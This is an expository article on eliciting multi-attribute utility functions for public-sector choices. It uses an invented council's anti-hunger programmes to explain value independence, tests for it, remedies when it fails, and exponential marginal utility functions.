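# Eliciting multi-attribute utility functions for public-sector decisions: value independence and exponential marginal utilities

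## Utility, attributes and a council's policy choice

Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision analysis that deals with choices whose outcomes are uncertain and matter in several ways at once. It rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if every outcome had a number, its utility, and the best option were the one with the highest average utility. The theorem guarantees that these numbers exist, but an analyst still has to obtain them by questioning the decision-makers, which is called elicitation.

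Public bodies often face choices of this kind. A food programme, for example, may keep people out of hospital and help children at school, but it also costs money. The British government has long issued guidance for officials on multi-criteria analysis, the wider family of methods, most recently the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024).

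The example throughout is an invented council that wants to reduce the harm hunger does in its area. It judges every policy on four attributes. An attribute is a measurable aspect of the outcome that the decision maker cares about.

| Attribute | Worst level | Best level |
|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition admissions avoided per year | 0 | 100 |
| Points of school attainment gap closed | 0 | 10 |
| Serious disorder incidents avoided | 0 | 5 |
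| Cost | £10 million | £0 |

The attainment gap is the difference in school results between poorer pupils and the rest. The council measures all three benefits so that more is better, so it counts admissions avoided rather than admissions. For cost, less is better, and the best level is £0.

### The standard gamble

The theory's basic question involves a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between. For the council, the best is 100 admissions avoided, 10 points closed and 5 incidents avoided at no cost, and the worst is no benefit for £10 million. The analyst describes an intermediate outcome and asks the officer to choose between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The officer will probably gamble at p = 0.95 and probably not at p = 0.10. At some value of p in between, the officer is indifferent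 between the two options, and that value is the utility of the intermediate outcome. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0.

Suppose the council must choose between two programmes costing £5 million each. One is an established scheme of school meals whose results everybody knows: 50 admissions avoided, 5 points closed, 2 incidents avoided. The other is new. It has an even chance of working well (90 admissions, 9 points, 4 incidents) or badly (10 admissions, 1 point, no incidents). The officer's answers to three gambles are 0.60 for the established scheme's outcome, 0.85 for the new scheme's good result and 0.20 for its bad one. The expected utility of the new scheme is then

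0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.525,

and the council should keep the established scheme, at 0.60. It should switch only if the chance of the good result rose above about 62 per cent.

Averaging is the right way to combine the answers because each answer is an indifference probability. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, sets out the argument as five rules. Under the first three, the decision maker can list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, rank the outcomes, and name an indifference probability for each. The fourth rule allows a swap. Since the officer is indifferent between the good result and a 0.85 chance of the best outcome, the analyst may replace one with the other. After all the swaps, the new scheme is a 0.525 chance of the best outcome and the established scheme is a 0.60 chance, with the worst outcome otherwise. Under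 the fifth rule, the officer chooses the established scheme because it has the better chance. The argument holds for any number of attributes.

Abbas concludes that anybody who maximises some other score must break one of the five rules. Laboratory subjects have broken them repeatedly, most famously in the Allais paradox. The rules therefore serve better as a standard for a considered decision than as a description of how officials behave. Abbas also notes that some choices need no utilities. If even the bad result of the new scheme beat the established one on every attribute, the council could choose the new scheme without assessing utilities.

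The officer is not choosing for personal benefit. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, observed that an administrator answers to superiors, respected staff and outside constituencies, which may leave little room for the administrator's own values. The first step of the procedure Edwards proposed was to identify whose utilities the analysis should maximise.

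### Ranking sure outcomes and ranking lotteries

A value function ranks sure outcomes by preference. A utility function also ranks lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with their probabilities, by their average utility. As Panchal notes in the teaching slides *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, every utility function is a value function, but not every value function is a utility function.

Squaring the officer's three numbers, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.85, gives 0.04, 0.36 and about 0.72. The order of the sure outcomes is unchanged, so the squares make an equally good value function. But the new scheme now averages 0.38 against 0.36 for the established one, so the recommendation is reversed. If a council scores its options on a scale suited only to ranking, then averages those scores over uncertain results, it may get the wrong answer with no sign of the error.

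The new scheme's average results are 50 admissions, 5 points and 2 incidents, the same results that the established scheme delivers for certain. The officer prefers the established scheme, and this preference for a sure result over a lottery with the same average is called risk aversion. In the officer's utilities, each improvement adds less than the one before. Moving from the bad result to the middling one adds 0.40, and an equal further step to the good result adds only 0.25.

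People can be risk averse about outcomes other than money. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, compared a policy that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none, and judged that most people would accept the sure loss of half. Keeney gave this as a plausible judgement and cited no survey. Someone who thought losing half the fish was as bad as losing all of them would reasonably prefer the gamble.

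Some analysts distrust these questions. In Edwards's experience, choices among hypothetical options were "unreliable and unrepresentative of real preferences", and they bored busy officials into accepting whatever answer the sequence of questions suggested. Edwards asked for direct ratings instead. The complaint is serious, particularly because the best outcome in the council's gamble, avoiding 100 admissions at no cost, is unrealistic. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, also listed the need for such extreme questions as a shortcoming of existing practice. But ratings of sure outcomes carry no information about risk. An analyst who rated each of the council's programmes at its average result would call them equal, and the officer does not think they are. When options differ mainly in their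 uncertainty, some question about gambles seems hard to avoid.

### Choosing the attributes

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defined an attribute as a scale that shows how far the decision maker has achieved an objective. For example, admissions avoided per year is an attribute for the objective "better health". Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, wanted attributes to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and thought that analysts usually give too little attention to choosing them. Often no ideal scale exists. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, a 2020 paper on a real council's decisions, reported that there was no direct measure of household food security, so the council's officers named education, health and social unrest as stand-ins.

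The list should also cover what matters. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), which the 2024 guidance replaced, suggested that a team first ask what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, then check for any major category it had overlooked. The team could drop a criterion on which all the options perform alike, though with care, since a later option might differ. Six to twenty criteria was the typical range. Edwards was stricter. He held that eight is plenty and fifteen too many, and hoped the list would not be complete, because when an official divides 100 points of importance among many attributes, and some matter far more than others, the lesser ones get weights too small to count. The two positions are closer than they look, since an omission does harm when the options differ substantially on the missing attribute and the officials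 care about the difference, and a short list of broad attributes can avoid such omissions.

Cost also belongs on the list of attributes. Edwards gave it a minus sign, except when the budget was fixed. In that case, the analyst leaves cost out of the scoring and funds programmes in descending order of benefit per pound until the money runs out.

The Department for Communities and Local Government says public decisions can be especially prone to double counting. Transport appraisals sometimes list both the number of accidents prevented and their money value. The invented council would make the same mistake if it added a fifth attribute for hospital spending saved on malnutrition. Each avoided admission would then count twice, and the council would favour health programmes more than its officers intend.

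To prevent this, Abbas separates direct from indirect value attributes and includes only the direct ones in the function. The distinction comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. A house buyer cares directly about the total cost of a house, but only indirectly about maintenance, which is part of that total. If two houses are alike in everything else, including total cost, the buyer doesn't care how much of the total is maintenance. For a buyer who took pride in a house that needs little upkeep, maintenance would be a direct attribute.

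Education may not belong on the council's list of attributes. Edwards remarked that the value of an education is the value of what the educated person can then do, which would make a narrower attainment gap a means to better health and less disorder later. Abbas's test shows whether the officers see it that way. The analyst describes two outcomes with the same admissions, disorder and cost, both now and in the future, but the gap closes by 2 points in one and by 8 in the other. Officers who are indifferent between the two are treating education as a means. If they prefer the 8-point reduction, they value education for another reason, perhaps fairness between children or the pleasure of learning, and it should stay on the list.

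The words "and in the future" matter in that question because the admissions scale counts only one year's admissions. If closing the gap prevents illness twenty years from now, the scale does not count that benefit, so even officers who value education purely as a means would lose something by removing it from the list. They could keep it as a proxy for long-run health, provided they understood it that way when weighing it. The invented council's officers prefer the 8 points, so education remains on the list as an end.

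Double counting is easy to confuse with correlation. Hungry children learn badly, so programmes that avoid admissions will often close the attainment gap as well, and the two scores will rise together across the options. This correlation is not a fault in itself if the officers want both outcomes. But Edwards warned that two closely correlated attributes can end up with more or less combined weight than the decision maker would give the pair. Edwards's remedy was to merge them where possible and otherwise to check that weight. *Directed expected utility networks* (2016), in work on food security, raised the further possibility that the value of a given level of attainment depends on health.

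### Why nobody judges every outcome

Once the attributes are fixed, the analyst could in principle ask a standard gamble about every outcome. With only five levels of each of the four attributes, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 admissions avoided, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 outcomes. The best and worst have utilities 1 and 0 by convention, which leaves 623 gambles. At a minute each, these would take more than ten hours, and they still would not give the utility of an outcome with 60 admissions avoided.

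Besides the time it takes, direct assessment has three defects listed in Panchal's slides: it does not use any pattern in the decision maker's preferences, the judgements are hard to make, and the result is awkward to use in later calculations. To judge a gamble over whole outcomes, the officer has to keep twelve numbers in mind, four for each of three outcomes, as well as a probability.

Analysts usually reduce the number of judgements by assuming some structure. If the officer's utility is a weighted sum of one function per attribute, the analyst needs three intermediate levels on each of four scales and then four weights, which makes 16 judgements instead of 623. Keeney and Sicherman state that, in general, n attributes require n single-attribute functions and n weights. This reduction depends on value independence, which means roughly that the officer does not care how the attributes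 vary together. An officer's preferences may well violate this condition.

### The order of work

Keeney called preference assessment the weakest link in applying decision analysis to problems with several objectives, and recommended verifying the assumptions with the decision maker before assessing any parameters. For a function over several attributes, the steps are as follows.

1. The officers and the analyst agree on the attributes and on a worst and best level for each.
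2. The analyst tests the independence conditions, by asking whether the officers' preferences on one attribute shift when the others change and whether they care about combinations.
3. The analyst elicits a marginal utility function for each attribute, meaning the utility function of that attribute alone, scaled from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. (Economists use "marginal utility" for something else, a derivative.)
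4. The officers set the weights. The weight of an attribute is the utility gained by moving it from worst to best while the others stay at their worst.
5. The analyst puts new questions to the officers and compares their answers with what the finished function implies.

The analyst tests for independence early because a failure changes the form of the function and therefore the questions to ask. The analyst sets the weights after the scales because each weight depends on the range of its scale. If the council's admissions scale had stopped at 50, the move from worst to best would be worth less, and its weight should be lower. In the last step, the analyst compares the finished function with the officer's direct answers. If the function gave the established meals scheme a utility of 0.75 but the officer had said 0.60, the officer would have to decide which of the two to change.

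## Value independence: what it requires and how to test it

The officer's comparison of two lotteries determines whether 16 judgements can replace 623. In both lotteries, a fair coin decides the results for health and education, while disorder and cost stay fixed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 100 admissions avoided, 10 points closed | 0 admissions avoided, 0 points closed |
| Lottery B | 100 admissions avoided, 0 points closed | 0 admissions avoided, 10 points closed |

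Lottery A gives an even chance of good results in both health and education or bad results in both. Lottery B gives an even chance of good health with bad education or bad health with good education. Both lotteries offer a 50% chance of avoiding 100 admissions and a 50% chance of closing the gap by 10 points, so they differ only in how the results are paired.

The marginal distribution of an attribute gives the probabilities of its levels, regardless of the levels of the other attributes. An officer's preferences satisfy value independence if they depend only on these marginal distributions. Such an officer is indifferent between A and B. The indifference must also hold for 20 and 60 admissions as well as 0 and 100, for any other two levels of admissions, for any two levels of attainment, and for any fixed levels of disorder and cost. The same applies to every other pair of attributes. Many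 authors call this condition "additive independence". An older name, "marginality", goes back to Raiffa's *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969).

An officer can reasonably prefer either lottery. One who chooses B wants the programme to achieve something however the coin lands. One who chooses A may think that schooling does little for a hungry child, so half the package is worth much less than half the value of the whole. Both preferences are compatible with the axioms of expected utility. Economists also call one of those axioms independence, but it concerns the mixing of lotteries, not attributes. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, treat the two ideas separately. Value independence is an extra assumption about one person's tastes, so the analyst has to check it for that person.

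Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain a preference for B either, because A and B carry the same risk on admissions and the same risk on attainment. Someone who prefers B dislikes having both bad results at once.

### Fishburn's theorem

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn observed that most procedures for rating people or products by several criteria relied on independence, often without stating it, and that nobody had defined the idea satisfactorily in terms of gambles. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, supplied a definition and linked it to the additive form. Value independence holds exactly when the utility function is

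u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ is the marginal utility function of one attribute and each kᵢ is its weight. The case of two attributes needs only fair coins, which is how Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, defined independence there.

Let x be admissions avoided and y be points closed. The worst level of each is 0, and the best levels are x\* and y\*. Set u(0, 0) = 0 and u(x\*, y\*) = 1, and suppose value independence holds.

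1. Take any levels x and y. One lottery gives an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0). Another gives an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y).
2. Both lotteries give x or 0 with equal chances, and y or 0 with equal chances. By value independence the officer is indifferent between them, so their expected utilities are equal: ½u(x, y) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(x, 0) + ½u(0, y).
3. Doubling both sides and using u(0, 0) = 0 gives u(x, y) = u(x, 0) + u(0, y).
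4. Write k₁ for u(x\*, 0) and k₂ for u(0, y\*). Both are positive if the officer cares about both attributes. Define u₁(x) = u(x, 0)/k₁ and u₂(y) = u(0, y)/k₂, each of which runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best.
5. Substituting these into line 3 gives u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y). At the best levels this becomes 1 = k₁ + k₂, so the weights sum to one.

For the converse, suppose u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y). The expected utility of any lottery is then k₁ times the average of u₁(x) plus k₂ times the average of u₂(y). The first average depends only on the marginal distribution of admissions, and the second only on that of attainment, so two lotteries with the same marginal distributions have the same expected utility, and the officer is indifferent between them.

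Value independence is a claim about every possible lottery, but an analyst can test it with coin tosses alone, because line 2 of the proof uses nothing else. The outcomes (x, 0) and (0, y) also have to make sense to the officer, even if no real policy would produce them, because the theory covers every combination of levels. The phrase "whole product sets" in Fishburn's title refers to this full coverage.

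With four attributes, the analyst can test the six pairs one at a time, as long as the indifference holds at all levels of the other two attributes. The utility gained by raising admissions avoided from 0 to x then depends only on x, and not on attainment, disorder or cost. Applying the same argument to each of the other attributes in turn gives the full sum.

### Weaker conditions

Value independence is the strongest of four conditions that analysts commonly check. When it fails, it helps to know which of the others an officer does satisfy. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) defines the conditions.

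*Preferential independence* concerns outcomes that are certain. An attribute is preferentially independent of the rest if the officer ranks its levels in the same order whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. Abbas gives a counterexample in which how thick someone wants the peanut butter in a sandwich depends on the thickness of the jelly. Each of the council's attributes probably meets the condition, since avoiding more admissions is better at any level of attainment, disorder and cost.

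*Utility independence* extends the same idea to lotteries on the attribute. An officer's preferences can satisfy preferential independence but not utility independence. Suppose that avoiding 0, 50 and 100 admissions has utilities of 0, 0.35 and 0.50 when the attainment gap stays as it is, and 0.50, 0.70 and 1.00 when the gap closes by 10 points. The officer prefers to avoid more admissions in both cases, but the preference between lotteries changes. If the gap stays as it is, the officer prefers avoiding 50 for certain (0.35) to an even chance of avoiding 0 or 100 (expected utility 0.25). If the gap closes by 10 points, the officer prefers the gamble (0.75 against 0.70). Perhaps success in the schools makes a failure on health easier to bear. Abbas describes the opposite change in a medical example, where a patient always wants more money to spend but becomes less willing to gamble with it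 as health improves.

*Mutual utility independence* requires every group of attributes, not just each single one, to be utility independent of the rest. With two attributes, this is the same as each being utility independent of the other, so an example of the difference needs three. Suppose that cost is fixed and the officer is risk neutral on every scale, so utility rises in proportion along each. Avoiding all 5 disorder incidents adds 0.3 whatever else happens. Closing the attainment gap by 10 points adds 0.2 if no admissions are avoided, rising steadily to 0.5 if 100 are. Avoiding 100 admissions adds 0.2 if the gap stays open and 0.5 if it closes by 10 points. Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, because the others change how much it adds but not the officer's preferences among gambles on it. But disorder and attainment as a pair are not utility independent of admissions,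 because the officer would prefer the full gain on disorder if no admissions are avoided and the full gain on attainment if 100 are.

*Value independence* can fail even when mutual utility independence holds. Suppose an officer ranks sure outcomes on health and education by adding two scores, each worth up to half a point, and has an exponential utility function over the total that flattens as the total rises. Abbas derives this form for someone who receives cash in two different years, and shows that it is a product of one function per year, not a sum. With a moderately flattening curve, totals of 0, one half and 1 have utilities of 0, 0.73 and 1. Lottery A, which gives an even chance of a total of 0 or 1, has an expected utility of 0.50. Lottery B, which always gives a total of one half, has a utility of 0.73. The officer therefore prefers B, whereas value independence requires indifference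 between the two. Confirming that an official trades off sure outcomes additively therefore does not confirm value independence.

If value independence holds, a programme with higher expected marginal utility on every attribute is also better overall, so the analyst can discard the inferior programme before eliciting any weights. Without value independence, a programme that is better on every attribute can be worse overall. Ha and Haddawy show this with an extreme case in which utility is the product of the scores on two attributes. The three possible results score 1 on health and 0 on education, 0 on health and 1 on education, and 1/3 on both. Programme A has an even chance of the first two results. Programme B gives each of those with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. A averages 1/2 on each attribute and B only 5/12, but the first two results have a utility of 0, so A's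 expected utility is 0 and B's is 1/18.

### When officials say that attributes are related

When asked, most officials will say that health and education are related. This may have nothing to do with value independence, so the analyst has to find out what they mean.

An official who says that two attributes are dependent often means that one causes the other. Suppose that the attainment gap closes with probability 0.8 if malnutrition falls and 0.2 if it does not. A programme with an even chance of reducing malnutrition then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of closing the gap. Both results are good with probability 0.4, both are bad with probability 0.4, and each mixed result has probability 0.1. If the two results were unconnected, each still with an even chance, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. Each attribute has the same marginal distribution in both cases,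 so an official whose preferences satisfy value independence is indifferent between them.

The causal link still matters, but it belongs in the probability model. If a better programme raises the chance of reducing malnutrition from 0.5 to 0.8, it also raises the chance of closing the gap, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An analyst who left out the link would miss that gain. An analyst who includes it can still add up the utilities as before.

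An official may instead mean that the worth of one attribute depends on the level of the other, which does break value independence. In Abbas's example, the wealth that would compensate somebody for losing some air depends on how much air is left. Shoes are another example, since each shoe in a pair is useful only with the other. Von Winterfeldt (1976) remarks in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences* that people would presumably prefer an even chance of getting both shoes or neither to an even chance of getting only the left or only the right.

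The two kinds of relation can occur separately or together, and *Directed expected utility networks* represents both in one diagram, with some arrows for probabilities and others for preferences. When both occur, each affects how much the other matters. The officer who gives a single success a utility of 0.73 values the causally linked situation above at about 0.55 and the unconnected one at about 0.62, because linked results more often fail together. Ha and Haddawy prove, however, that if the attributes vary independently under each programme and each attribute is utility independent, a programme that is better on every attribute is better overall even without value independence. They do not show that an additive function would be safe in such cases. When one programme is better on health and another on education, an additive function may still rank them differently from a non-additive one.

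An analyst can use one question to distinguish preferences from causal links between attributes. The analyst tells the official to take the admissions figure as settled, then asks whether closing the gap by 5 points would be worth more, less or the same if that figure were different. An official who answers "the same, but it would be harder to achieve" is describing a causal link.

The remaining possibility is that the official has noticed double counting, as with admissions avoided and the hospital spending they save. Lottery B is then hard to make sense of because it offers 100 admissions avoided with no spending saved. If an official finds a mixed outcome contradictory, and not merely unlikely, the two attributes probably count the same benefit, and changing the form of the utility function can't correct that.

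### Experiments

Researchers have known since the early 1970s that people often fail the test. Von Winterfeldt reviews four early experiments, on cigarettes and candy, rented apartments, used cars, and a mixture of holidays and jobs. In the apartment study, students' rankings of sure outcomes fitted an additive model, but their choices between gambles systematically violated value independence. The study of holidays and jobs also found some violations among people whose rankings of sure outcomes were additive, though it had few subjects.

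Additive functions still predicted overall preferences well. Von Winterfeldt explains this apparent conflict with an older argument that when more of each attribute is better and people answer with some error, a weighted sum will closely match almost any pattern of preference. A high correlation between an additive score and an official's ratings is therefore weak evidence of value independence. The paired lotteries are a better test because any additive function must score both lotteries in a pair equally.

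Von Winterfeldt's own experiment used such lotteries. In two sessions, 18 students and staff of the University of Southern California compared coin-toss gambles for petrol (up to 16 gallons) and ground beef (up to 10 pounds), knowing that they would play some of the gambles for real. In the test of value independence, one gamble paired the larger amount of petrol with the smaller amount of beef, like lottery B, and the other paired the larger amounts of both, like lottery A. Each row below covers 36 responses to the gambles in one arrangement and 36 to the same gambles with left and right swapped.

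| Two levels of beef | Chose the balanced gamble | Indifferent | Extra value of the balanced gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 pounds | 81% and 78% | 8% and 19% | $1.23 and $1.36 |
| 0 and 5 pounds | 83% and 72% | 14% and 18% | $0.75 and $0.57 |
| 5 and 10 pounds | 59% and 53% | 22% and 22% | $0.90 and $0.83 |

Value independence predicts indifference in every cell, but only about one response in six showed indifference. The departures all leaned towards the gamble that would win something on either toss, a preference economists call multivariate risk aversion or correlation aversion. Three subjects showed this pattern in all 18 of their relevant responses, and eight more deviated from it only once or twice.

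The preference was also deliberate, since the subjects kept their choices after von Winterfeldt pointed out that both gambles gave the same chances on each good. They said they would rather win something in both events than a lot in one and nothing in the other. Across subjects, the strength of the preference had almost no correlation with whether they valued sure bundles additively (−0.03), which supports the point that rankings of sure bundles cannot show whether value independence holds. Its correlation with risk aversion was 0.41 for petrol and −0.20 for beef, but both figures are uncertain because there were only 18 subjects.

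One subject was indifferent in all 90 comparisons. He had worked out how the gambles were built, and said the stakes were too small to care about. When the experimenter multiplied every amount by ten, he chose the balanced gambles, as most of the other subjects had. Indifference in a questionnaire may therefore mean only that the stakes are too small.

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, treated outcomes at different dates as the attributes. Their method measures attitudes to correlation without assuming a particular model of choice. On average, their subjects were correlation averse, both for lotteries whose outcomes tended to rise and fall together and for those whose outcomes moved in opposite directions.

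This is good evidence against assuming value independence by default for people's own consumption, but weaker evidence about officials. A council officer chooses for other people and among many programmes, so failure on both attributes in one programme may matter less to the officer than to a student with one gamble to play. But a programme that fails on every count is hard to defend in public, which could strengthen the preference for balance. Von Winterfeldt limited the findings to attributes that people can separate and trade off simply against money. Measured in money, the violations were modest, at about 15 per cent of the value of the better gamble.

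### A test protocol

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the standard text on these conditions. Analysts usually test them from weakest to strongest. The sequence below follows that order and adds precautions based on von Winterfeldt's results. The analyst questions each official separately, before anyone has proposed a form for the utility function.

1. *Set the scene.* The analyst describes each outcome as fact and says that a fair coin decides between them. The official is to ignore how likely such results would be in practice. The analyst then asks whether any combination of levels is impossible to imagine, which may reveal a duplicate attribute.
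2. *Check preferential independence.* The official chooses between 80 admissions avoided with 3 points closed and 40 admissions avoided with 7 points closed, first with disorder and cost at their worst levels and then with both at their best. The choice should stay the same. The analyst repeats this for other pairs of attributes.
3. *Check utility independence.* With no points closed, the official names the certain number of admissions avoided that is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. This number is the certainty equivalent. The analyst asks again with 5 points closed and with 10, and then varies disorder and cost. The answers should agree to within the official's ordinary imprecision.
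4. *Check value independence.* The official compares lotteries A and B for each of the six pairs of attributes. For each pair the analyst uses the full ranges and then half ranges, and sets the other two attributes first at their worst levels and then at their best. That makes 24 choices.
5. *Measure any preference.* For an official who prefers B, the analyst raises the cost of B until the two are equally good. If cost is one of the two attributes in the lotteries, the analyst can worsen a third attribute instead.
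6. *Discuss and repeat.* The analyst shows that both lotteries give the same chances on each attribute, asks for the official's reasons, and offers a chance to change the answer. A few of the questions come up again on another day.

If mutual utility independence holds, one comparison of A and B at the extreme levels is enough in step 4. The utility function then has the multiplicative form, which differs from the additive form by a single constant, and indifference between A and B means that constant is zero. But no short interview can establish mutual utility independence beyond doubt, so it is worth spending half an hour on the other comparisons.

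In step 3 the analyst elicits a new certainty equivalent at each level, because reusing an old one can mislead. Von Winterfeldt had subjects name the sure quantity of petrol that matched an even chance of 16 gallons or none. He then offered the two side by side, with various amounts of beef added to both. Subjects chose the sure quantity in 67 per cent of these comparisons and the gamble in 11 per cent. Even with no beef added, when the options were the two they had just called equal, 80 per cent of the responses favoured the sure quantity. An analyst who reused a match from one setting in another would have mistaken a faulty match for a failure of utility independence. Utility independence depends on whether the answers shift as the other attributes change. In the experiment they shifted a little, but von Winterfeldt could not conclusively reject utility independence.

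The wording can also bias an official toward B, for example if the analyst calls B "balanced" or "hedged" or calls A "all or nothing". The analyst should label the lotteries neutrally, vary which one appears on the left, and mix in some comparisons where the chances on one attribute do differ, so that the official cannot learn to answer "no preference" by rule. The analyst should give the explanation in step 6 only after the official has made a first choice, because someone who has just heard that the chances are equal may feel obliged to be indifferent. The official should always be able to answer "no preference", but if they do so every time, the analyst should raise the stakes, for example by using results for a whole region. Describing some outcomes as admissions suffered instead of admissions avoided can also show whether the answers depend on whether the official is thinking of losses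 or gains.

A small or inconsistent preference between A and B does not mean that value independence fails. If an official prefers B in one session and A in the next, or would pay only £20,000 to get B rather than A on a £5 million programme, the additive form is a fair description. Value independence does fail if the preference runs the same way across levels, survives the explanation and is worth a substantial part of the budget. Von Winterfeldt distinguishes such purposeful violations from biases, which the analyst should try to correct. Using an additive function despite a purposeful violation would overrule the official.

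### What to do when the test fails

The official's reasons usually suggest a remedy, and the easiest one is to redefine the attributes. For example, counting pairs of shoes avoids the need for a complicated function of left and right shoes. If the council's officers say that attainment matters mainly for children who are well enough to benefit from it, the analyst might replace the attainment scale with the number of children who are both well nourished and reaching the expected standard. The officers would then have to check that the new attribute and admissions avoided do not count the same children twice.

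Merging two attributes into one group takes more work. The officer judges combinations of health and education directly, while disorder and cost stay separate. With five levels each, health and education have 25 combinations, of which 23 need a judgement once the best and worst are fixed. Disorder and cost each add three intermediate levels, and there are three weights to set, so the total is 32 judgements. This is twice the 16 needed for the additive form, but far fewer than the 623 needed to judge combinations of all four attributes.

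The analyst can also narrow the ranges. If every real option would avoid between 30 and 60 admissions, the lotteries do not need to run from 0 to 100. In the simplest case, where each point of attainment becomes steadily more valuable as health improves, halving both ranges halves what each attribute is worth but quarters the difference between A and B. The petrol and beef experiment roughly fits this pattern. Halving the range of beef alone cut the average premium for the balanced gamble from about $1.30 to $0.66 at the lower levels and $0.87 at the upper ones, so the violation shrank but did not disappear. A later option outside the narrowed range would require a new test.

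When none of this is enough, the analyst needs a richer function and can use the earlier steps of the protocol to help choose it. The multiplicative form suits an official whose preferences satisfy mutual utility independence. The multilinear form suits one for whom only the single attributes, not groups of them, are utility independent. If only a few pairs of attributes cause the problem, a third form adds up functions of small groups of attributes, and these groups may overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, call the condition for this form generalised additive independence and credit it to Fishburn. It requires the official to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. Value independence is the special case in which every group has one member.

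Suppose that health interacts with education and also with disorder, but that education and disorder do not interact with each other. With cost fixed, the function is then

u(education, health, disorder) = f(education, health) + g(health, disorder).

The official's answers determine the total but not the two parts. An analyst can add any function of health to f and subtract it from g without changing the utility of any outcome. In an example from Braziunas and Boutilier, a part gives one pair of levels a score of 10 and another a score of 5, and an equally valid split of the same function gives them 5 and 10. A council that published f as "the value of education and health" would be publishing an arbitrary choice. To fix the parts, the analyst has to choose a reference level for each attribute, such as its worst, and define f as the utility of education and health when disorder is at its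 reference level. The officers can then answer questions about education and health with disorder held at that level. Only the later step of putting f and g on a common scale requires comparing complete outcomes.

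## Exponential and linear marginal utility functions

If an officer's preferences satisfy value independence, the utility function is a weighted sum of marginal functions, but the analyst must still determine the shape of each one. Most analysts choose a standard shape that they can fit with one or two answers, rather than plotting each curve through many answers. The simplest is a straight line, u(x) = x/R on a scale from 0 to R. Each avoided admission then adds the same utility, and the officer cares only about a programme's average result. The other common choice is an exponential curve, which for a risk-averse officer rises steeply at first and then flattens.

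### Constant risk aversion

The slope of a utility function, u′, is the utility that one more unit of x adds. For a risk-averse person, the slope falls as x rises, so its rate of change, u″, is negative. The ratio −u″/u′, which economists call absolute risk aversion, measures how fast the slope falls in proportion to its size. Doubling all the utilities doubles both u″ and u′, so the ratio doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of utility.

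The exponential function follows from setting this ratio equal to a constant c, the risk aversion coefficient.

1. If −u″/u′ = c, the slope falls at a constant proportional rate, so u′(x) = Ae^(−cx) for some positive number A.
2. Integrating gives u(x) = B − (A/c)e^(−cx).
3. The worst level has utility 0, so B = A/c and u(x) = (A/c)(1 − e^(−cx)).
4. The best level, R, has utility 1, so A/c = 1/(1 − e^(−cR)).

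The result is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−cx)) / (1 − e^(−cR)).

For admissions avoided, R is 100. If c = 0.00822, the function describes an officer who finds 40 admissions avoided for certain as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Each further admission avoided then adds about 0.8 per cent less utility than the one before. Avoiding the first 50 admissions adds 0.60 to utility, and avoiding the second 50 adds only 0.40.

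The coefficient c depends on the attribute's units. If the council counted admissions in tens, c would be 0.0822 but the curve would be the same. An analyst therefore can't directly compare c for admissions with c for disorder incidents. The product cR, here 0.822, has no units and measures how curved the function is over its whole range.

As c approaches 0, the curve approaches a straight line. For small c, e^(−cx) is close to 1 − cx, so the numerator is close to cx, the denominator is close to cR, and their ratio approaches x/R. At c = 0.001, the utility of avoiding 50 admissions is down to 0.51. At c = 0 the formula gives 0/0, so a spreadsheet needs x/R as a separate case. A negative c gives a curve that steepens as x rises, which describes a risk-seeking person.

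An official can't say whether −u″/u′ is constant, but can answer the equivalent question of whether adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by the same amount. With c = 0.00822, an even chance of avoiding 0 or 50 admissions is worth the same as avoiding 22.4 for certain. If another programme is certain to avoid 50 more, the gamble becomes an even chance of avoiding 50 or 100, and its certainty equivalent also rises by 50, to 72.4.

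With an exponential marginal utility function, the certainty equivalent s of a lottery X satisfies e^(−cs) = E[e^(−cX)], where E is the average. Adding d to every prize multiplies the right-hand side by e^(−cd), so the new certainty equivalent is s + d.

Conversely, suppose that adding any amount d to every prize in a lottery raises its certainty equivalent by d. Then adding d to every prize never changes the officer's choice between two lotteries. The functions u(x + d) and u(x) therefore describe the same preferences and can differ only in their zero and unit, so u(x + d) = k·u(x) + m, where k and m depend on d but not on x. Differentiating twice gives u′(x + d) = k·u′(x) and u″(x + d) = k·u″(x). The ratio −u″/u′ is then the same at x + d as at x for every d, so it is constant, and u is linear if the constant is 0 and exponential otherwise.

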